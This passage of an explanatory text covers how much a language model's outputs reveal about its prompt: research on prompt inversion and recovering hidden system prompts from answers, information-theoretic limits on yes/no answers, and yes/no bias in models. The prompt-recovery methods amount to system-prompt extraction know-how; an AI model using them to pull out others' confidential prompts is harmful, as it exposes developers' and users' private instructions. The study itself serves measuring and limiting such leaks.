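bits. If the true question is the one about damage, $D$ is 0.014 bits. A reader would need about 475 independent answers to reach odds of 100 to 1. At temperature 0, every answer would be "Yes" and asking again would not help. Longer answers usually have a larger $D$, because many of their tokens depend on the prompt.

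### One answer or many

$D$ is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability, which the extended theorem rules out for exact numbers. Hu and colleagues conclude that with enough randomly drawn answers, the true prompt will fit better than any other. In principle, text can therefore identify a prompt as uniquely as a hidden state does, but searching all possible prompts for the best fit is very hard.

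SALVE, an approximate search method, can recover information about a prompt from answers with no visible connection to it. In one test, the system prompt told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and the user messages asked it to continue lists of numbers. SALVE used the same model to search for a system prompt that made 10,000 of these answers as probable as possible. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt it found named the right animal. For cats, one result described an assistant "with a profound love for cats", which paraphrases the original.

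Compared with using no system prompt, the recovered prompts improved fit about three quarters as much as the true prompt did. Unlike the stories that hinted at a secret word, these lists contained nothing that a person could recognize as a clue. The prompt's content could still be recovered, but only with thousands of answers and the model that wrote them.

Far fewer answers can be enough when the answers are ordinary prose. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, asked GPT-3.5 to guess a prompt about startup ideas. From one answer, it guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, all details that the model had added when it wrote the answer. From five answers to the same prompt, GPT-3.5 left those details out and picked up more of the actual request, including that it had asked for two ideas. Whatever stays the same across answers probably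 comes from the prompt, although a model's habits can also produce repetition, as with the stock jokes described earlier.

### Exact wording or meaning

Recovering the meaning of a prompt is much easier than recovering its wording. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained a small encoder that turns answers into vectors from which the original model, here Llama 2 7B Chat, can write the prompt. They tested it on user prompts with one answer each and on system prompts with eight answers each, to eight different questions:

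| Measure | User prompts, one answer | System prompts, eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly recovered | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Token F1 | 65.9 | 53.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 82.1 | 92.8 |
| Score from a GPT-4o judge | 74.5 | 94.2 |

Cosine similarity compares vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts, with 100 as the maximum. By this measure, the system prompts were easier to recover than the user prompts, although only 2 of 500 were recovered word for word. The system prompts are longer, which makes an exact match less likely, but eight answers give more evidence of their content. They may also have been unusually predictable, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from descriptions of real applications.

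Making answers more random gave prompts only limited protection. In a smaller comparison of user prompts, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced exact recovery from 6.9% to 4.6% and cosine similarity from 79 to 75.

Similarity scores can be hard to interpret, however. Li and Klabjan's best method averaged 90.1 on one set of prompts when one OpenAI model produced the vectors, and 71.2 when another did. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, guesses by GPT-4 with a token F1 of only 25 still had a cosine similarity of 79. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because its scores tend to be very high for every method. A prompt guess that scores 80 can therefore be a good reconstruction or little more than a text of the same general kind.

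The most recent method reads text backward. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, a paper from July 2026, trained a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. They had Qwen3-0.6B write a text of 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, reversed these texts, and trained a new model on them from scratch. They then trained it further on 400 real prompts with their answers. Given a single answer, the resulting model writes the prompt from its last token to its first. The table compares it with the best version of output2prompt on 100 other prompts from the same collection:

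| Measure | Previous-token prediction | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 64.8 | 25.4 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 21.0 |
| BLEU (matching word sequences) | 63.1 | 40.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 89.4 |

The 64.8 probably isn't the percentage of prompts recovered in full. Every such prompt would have a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would have to be at least 64.8, and it is lower. Both measures may count only tokens that are correct and in exactly the right position. That would explain why output2prompt does so badly on them but slightly better on ROUGE-L, which still counts matching words when an extra word shifts the rest of the prompt. The BLEU scores are better evidence that the new method recovers more of the original phrasing, though it is no better at recovering meaning.

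The reconstructed wording was also less accurate on unfamiliar material. When the further training used a different collection of prompts, BLEU fell from 63 to 26. When the answers came from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary, BLEU was only 17, but cosine similarity was still 84.

Suhail and colleagues also had their model write several possible prompts for the same answer. For an answer about researching competitors' prices, one of seven guesses matched the original prompt exactly: "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" Another was a question about what tactics a company could use to do this. A reader with only the answer couldn't be sure which guess was right. For many purposes this wouldn't matter, because the reconstructed prompts in the main test generally produced answers similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 88.

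## Answers of a few bits

Suppose a clerk gives a model a letter, asks whether Helen Marsh wants a refund, and tells it to answer only yes or no. The model may use the whole letter to arrive at "No", but someone who sees only that answer can learn very little about the letter. According to information theory, a yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit of information on average.

### The limit

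The limit follows from the formula for mutual information used earlier for secret words. If there are $N$ possible answers, then

$$I(\text{prompt}; \text{answer}) = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \le H(\text{answer}) \le \log_2 N$$

The first inequality holds because an entropy can't be negative, and the second because entropy is highest when all $N$ answers are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), on measuring information leaks from computer programs, proves the same limit. A program reaches this limit only if the secret determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) derives a version for a reader who already knows part of the text, such as the question.

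A yes/no answer has $N = 2$, so it reveals at most one bit. A series of $k$ yes/no answers can take $2^k$ forms and reveals at most $k$ bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

A prompt can hold far more information than a short answer. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a 300-token prompt carries at most about 5,100 bits. Ordinary text carries less because it is partly predictable. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small model's predictions to compress chat conversations to about 2.7 bits per token in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. At that rate, a 300-token prompt holds around 800 bits, hundreds of times as much as one yes/no answer.

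Most yes/no answers don't reach the limit. In the earlier example of two questions that a model would nearly always answer "Yes", the answer gives a reader only 0.004 bits of information about which one it was asked.

Limiting an answer to a few bits does little to protect a small secret. If a competitor already knows everything in the prompt except whether the shop is about to go bankrupt, a one-bit answer is enough to reveal it.

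### One bit that depends on every name

Suppose a clerk gives a language model a list of customers who have complained and asks whether the number of names is even. Adding or removing one name changes the correct answer, so every name has a large influence on it.

A reader still learns almost nothing from the answer about who is on the list. If the shop has 20 customers and each has an independent 50% chance of having complained, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible lists. The answer rules out half of them, which leaves 19 of the 20 bits unknown. Each customer still has a 50% chance of being on the list. Only a reader who already knew about 19 of the customers could work out whether the twentieth had complained.

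Some methods for measuring influence would also give wrong scores on this question. Leave-one-out ablation would correctly give every name a high score, but ContextCite would score every name close to zero. ContextCite fits a linear model to random removals, and in a random selection of names, knowing whether any one name is present doesn't help predict whether the total is even.

In practice the answer would probably carry less than one bit, because models often miscount. If a model got the answer wrong at random 10% of the time, the answer would carry $1 - H(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits.

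### Guessing a secret in one try

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs. Researchers measure this in more than one way. According to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019), Shannon entropy, the $H$ used so far, reflects the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a secret, while a related measure, min-entropy, reflects the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

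A yes/no answer can at most double that chance. The proof comes from Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*. Before seeing an answer, the best guess is the most probable secret, which is right with probability $\max_x p(x)$. Afterwards, the best guess is the most probable secret given the answer $y$. Its average chance of being right is

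$$\sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x) \;\le\; \max_x p(x) \cdot \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x) \;\le\; N \cdot \max_x p(x)$$

The last step holds because each of the $N$ terms in the sum is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. With $k$ yes/no answers, the chance is multiplied by at most $2^k$.

Suppose the prompt contains a random four-digit door code, which a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing. Here is what two questions would reveal:

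| Question | Information in the answer | Chance of guessing the code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code an even number? | 1 bit | 2 in 10,000 |
| Is the code 4831? | 0.0015 bits | 2 in 10,000 |

The second question carries hardly any information because the answer is almost always no. But the rare "yes" reveals the whole code, so on average the second question helps a guesser exactly as much as the first.

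With longer outputs, the two measures can rank risks in opposite order. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. One reveals the entire secret about one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, for an average of about 8.2 bits. The other always reveals the last nine bits. The second leaks more on average, but someone who sees its output has only a $2^{-55}$ chance of guessing the secret, compared with more than 1 in 8 for the first. The average number of bits leaked is therefore a poor measure of a password's safety, but a good measure of how much of a long prompt a reader could reconstruct.

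### What escapes the limit

The limit applies to everything the reader sees. An application that seems to give yes/no answers can reveal more than one bit per answer in several ways.

A whole-number percentage showing the model's confidence has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. The full list of next-token probabilities can reveal much more, and prompt inversion uses these probabilities to reconstruct the prompt. Adding an explanation removes most of the protection a short answer provides, because 30 tokens can carry up to 510 bits and a reason for an answer will often repeat facts from the prompt.

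A refusal is a third possible answer, which raises the limit from 1 bit to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. A refusal reveals the most when the model refuses only if the prompt contains something sensitive, because the refusal then shows that it does.

Repeating a question can add information if the answers are random, as described earlier, but the amount is limited. The order of the answers doesn't matter, so a reader can learn only from the number of "yes" answers. With 100 repetitions that number has 101 possible values, so the answers reveal at most 6.7 bits in total rather than 100. New questions can reveal more, because each can add a full bit. Someone who could ask without limit could recover a whole prompt by asking about its first word, then its second, and so on.

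To enforce the limit, a developer would have to cap the number of questions and use ordinary software to convert every output into one of two words. The software could then turn a refusal into "No", which would hide the refusal but make "No" less reliable as an answer.

### Ten answers from a stronger model

A few bits can be useful to a reader who already knows a lot. Rinberg and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a version of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, tries to solve a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Anyone with a copy of Haiku can regenerate the questions, so Opus has to send only its ten answers, which take ten bits. For comparison, Opus's full solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, average 1,083 tokens, or up to about 18,000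 bits.

The main result is the share of problems Haiku solved after the ten answers, out of those that it had failed and Opus had solved. This recovery rate was 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But the procedure also gives Haiku a chance to recheck its work. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions. The table shows the recovery rates in percent:

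| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
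| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku reached 67% on them without help. Over all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 21% with Opus's answers and 19% without them, so nearly all of the improvement came from Haiku rechecking its own work. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus had answered "yes" to every question.

The small advantage from Opus may be too high, because Opus had the correct solution when it answered. In a more realistic variant, Opus had to solve each problem itself, and a judge could end the exchange after five questions. Average recovery over all the problems that Haiku had failed was then 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without it. The variant made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. The control may also be flawed, because the paper describes it as the identical procedure, which suggests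 that Haiku also had the correct solution when it answered its own questions.

Haiku's choice of questions was a bigger obstacle than the limit of ten bits. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten questions like "Is the answer at least 500?" could have found any of them. Haiku instead asked about the steps of its solution, and often it checked each step of a method that was wrong from the start. With programs, it asked about things like type hints (labels for the kind of data a function accepts) rather than the actual bug. Many of its questions also had predictable answers, which carry less than one bit each, like tosses of the bent coin described at the start.

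When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, recovery rose to about 25% across all the problems. But in that case Haiku received ten sentences written by Opus, which carry far more than ten bits.

This method compresses answers rather than prompts. Both models have the full problem, and Haiku gets some information about the solution from the ten bits. Someone who had not seen the problem could learn almost nothing about it from ten yes-or-no answers.

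### Finding one document among a thousand

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tests a game that comes closer to recovering a prompt. One copy of a model has a single Wikipedia paragraph in its prompt. A second copy has $N$ paragraphs, including that one, and must identify it by asking the first copy exactly $\log_2 N$ yes/no questions. With 1,024 paragraphs, it gets ten questions, which is just enough if each question halves the remaining candidates.

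The paragraphs average 123 tokens, so a player who wins has recovered that much text, word for word, from ten bits. This doesn't break the limit, because the player already had all 1,024 texts and only had to find out which one was in the other prompt.

Six models played 68 games each, with between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs. The table shows how often they won, how often the answer to the first question was "yes", and how many bits an answer carries at that rate:

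| Model | Games won | "Yes" to first question | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82% | 49% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 41% | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75% | 34% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 49% | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 44% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 22% | 0.76 |

In one game with 1,024 paragraphs, Claude Opus 5 first asked whether the subject was an individual human being, the same question it asked with only 16 paragraphs. GPT-5.6 Sol asked whether the subject's name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. It is easier to split the names evenly with a question about letters, because the model can choose the cutoff. With 64 or more paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 asked questions about letters more than a fifth of the time, and three of the other models never did.

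Potash calculates that at 0.76 bits per question, ten questions would give Opus 7.6 of the 10 bits it needs and leave about five candidates. This probably overstates the problem, because Opus's later questions got a "yes" 35% of the time, which corresponds to 0.93 bits each. Ten questions would then yield about 9.2 bits and leave about two candidates.

Wrong answers hurt Opus's results more. Three models judged the answers in the lost games, and all three agreed on 34 errors by Opus. In 32 of these, Opus had wrongly answered "No". For example, it said the subject was not a woman, although the paragraph began by calling Daniella Alonso an American actress. The instructions had warned against defaulting to "No". Potash estimates that about 90% of Opus's answers were right. If every error was a wrong "No", and "Yes" and "No" were equally likely to be correct, each answer would carry about 0.61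 bits.

The copy asking the questions can't detect such an error. In a pilot game with 32 paragraphs, the target was about a Spanish media group, and the model answered "No" to a question about Europe. An early version of the instructions had told it to rely only on the document, which didn't mention that Spain is in Europe. The remaining questions were well chosen but led to the wrong paragraph. Errors also add up over a game, as they do when a model copies a long text. The other five models together won 95% of games with 4 paragraphs and 55% of games with 1,024.

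### Yes/no bias

If a model tends to give the same answer whatever the question, its answers carry less information about the prompt. When 95% of its yes-or-no answers are "no", each carries at most 0.29 bits on average. The bias can also mislead anyone who takes a single answer at face value.

Daniel Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as whether a clause was valid or void, while another asked for a yes or no on whether it was valid. The models showed the opposite tendency, choosing "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral wording. Tests in German and Polish showed no clear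 pattern.

Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" whatever it means, since "no" also seemed common when they were asked whether they disagreed that a clause was valid. But the paper's counts suggest a different explanation. Answering "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with how often the models chose "valid" in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times in the neutral version but gave the equivalent "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models show the same kind of drop. With both wordings, then, the models moved toward rejecting the statement, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". Confusion over the double negative might explain part of the shift on the question about disagreeing.

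*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with statements about values. Models supported 74.5% of the statements when they could give a graded rating, but 60.7% when they had to choose between two answers. Using a statistical analysis, the paper attributed the difference to a tendency to oppose the statements and found no significant preference for either answer word.

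One cause may be missing knowledge. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to say "no" when they don't know enough to answer. Supplying relevant text or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced this tendency. Missing knowledge can't explain why Opus denied that an actress was a woman, because the paragraph contained the answer.

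*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no", and that current reasoning models still do this. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no", and reports the lower figure. A model that always says "yes" scores 0, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it 50% on a balanced test.

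### Word, position or verdict

A model answering a yes/no question might favor the word "no", the option printed last, or agreeing with the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these effects in 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas from ten models with different amounts of reasoning.

The basic method is to ask about the same plan twice, once so that "yes" expresses support and once so that "no" does. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model supports the plan in the two versions, then

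$$\text{stance} = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of sending Marsh a free leg, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes this. Its stance is 0.1, which is slight support, and its bias is −0.7, which is a strong tendency to answer "no". Judging by the first question alone, the model would seem to oppose the plan, and judging by the second alone, it would seem to strongly support it.

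Huang also varied which option came first, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from the order of the options.

GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased in the basic test, at −0.08. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict: it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In the yes/no version, some bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this affirmative bias. Reversing the question and averaging the answers is a useful check, but a good result doesn't show that a model is free of bias.

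The wording mattered most in close cases. When a model clearly favored one course of action, it usually gave the same answer to both versions of the question. The test used only familiar dilemmas, so the biases may be larger or smaller for questions of fact.

When a model's probabilities are available, calibration can correct some of the bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a method from 2021 that first gives the model an input with no content, to measure its default probability for each answer. If the defaults are 30% "yes" and 70% "no", and a real question gets 40% "yes" and 60% "no", dividing each figure by its default gives 1.33 and 0.86. These rescale to 61% and 39%, so the corrected answer is "yes". The paper suggests that calibration can often remove such biases, but Huang found that the bias depended on the wording and labels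 as well as the model, so one correction may not suit every version of a question.

### Judging an answer by its first word

Researchers often save computation by reading the probabilities of a model's first token instead of letting it write an answer. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used this shortcut to estimate mutual information, which is how many bits a short answer carries about the input. They wrote 20 versions of the instructions for each of eight tasks and chose the version with the highest estimate for each task. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method got 90% of the way from the average version's accuracy to the best version's, without using any correct answers.

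The method works because mutual information is high when a model is confident about each input but doesn't give the same answer to all of them. High mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because swapping every yes and no would make the correct answers wrong without changing the mutual information.

Sorensen and colleagues checked the shortcut on one task, filling in a missing word in a story. Requiring the complete word to match, rather than only its first token, lowered accuracy by just 0.03 on average. But they tested older models that only continued a text. A model that reasons first may give a different answer than it would have given immediately.

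Potash saw this happen in the pilot games, after turning off reasoning for the model that answered the questions. The model began one reply with "No", then corrected itself because the document was about biathlon, a winter sport, and ended with "Yes". A program that read only the first word would have recorded the wrong answer, and a one-word limit would have forced the model to give it. Potash turned reasoning back on for the main experiment.

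### What forced brevity costs

A model can reason at length even when its visible answer must be short. When Huang let models do this, the largest biases shrank. The overall bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, although its score in the basic test hardly changed. When asked for only a little reasoning, models often wrote none. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of its answers.

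More reasoning doesn't always help. Song and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step tended to worsen the bias toward "no". Their questions depended on factual knowledge, which reasoning can't supply, while the description of the dilemma in Huang's study contained all the information the models needed. In Potash's largest games, Grok 4.6 wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, and each won five of the eight.

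Requiring a strict output format can also interfere with a model's choice. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick any three items from a list and return them in JSON. It often returned the first three in their original order, which would happen by chance 0.14% of the time with a list of ten. When the model picked the items first and put them into JSON in a second step, it returned the first three in order 37% to 81% less often, and it returned the right number of items more often. Current models handle JSON much better, so the effect may now be smaller.

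Shortening an answer after the model has worked it out seems to reduce accuracy much less. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve AIME problems and then rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. Accuracy was about 70% with both the full and the shortened solutions. None of these experiments varied the length limit while keeping the amount of reasoning the same, so they don't show how much a one-word answer reduces accuracy in general.

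In Huang's last experiment, the models stated their decisions in their own words instead of answering yes or no, and two other models classified each decision separately. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and they agreed on 99.3% of those that both had scored. The results correlated strongly with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas, typically at 0.87.

The furniture shop could use the same arrangement. One model would read Marsh's letter and write a full answer, a second would reduce it to "yes" or "no", and the software would show only that word. The first model could reason at length, and a reader would still learn at most one bit about the letter.
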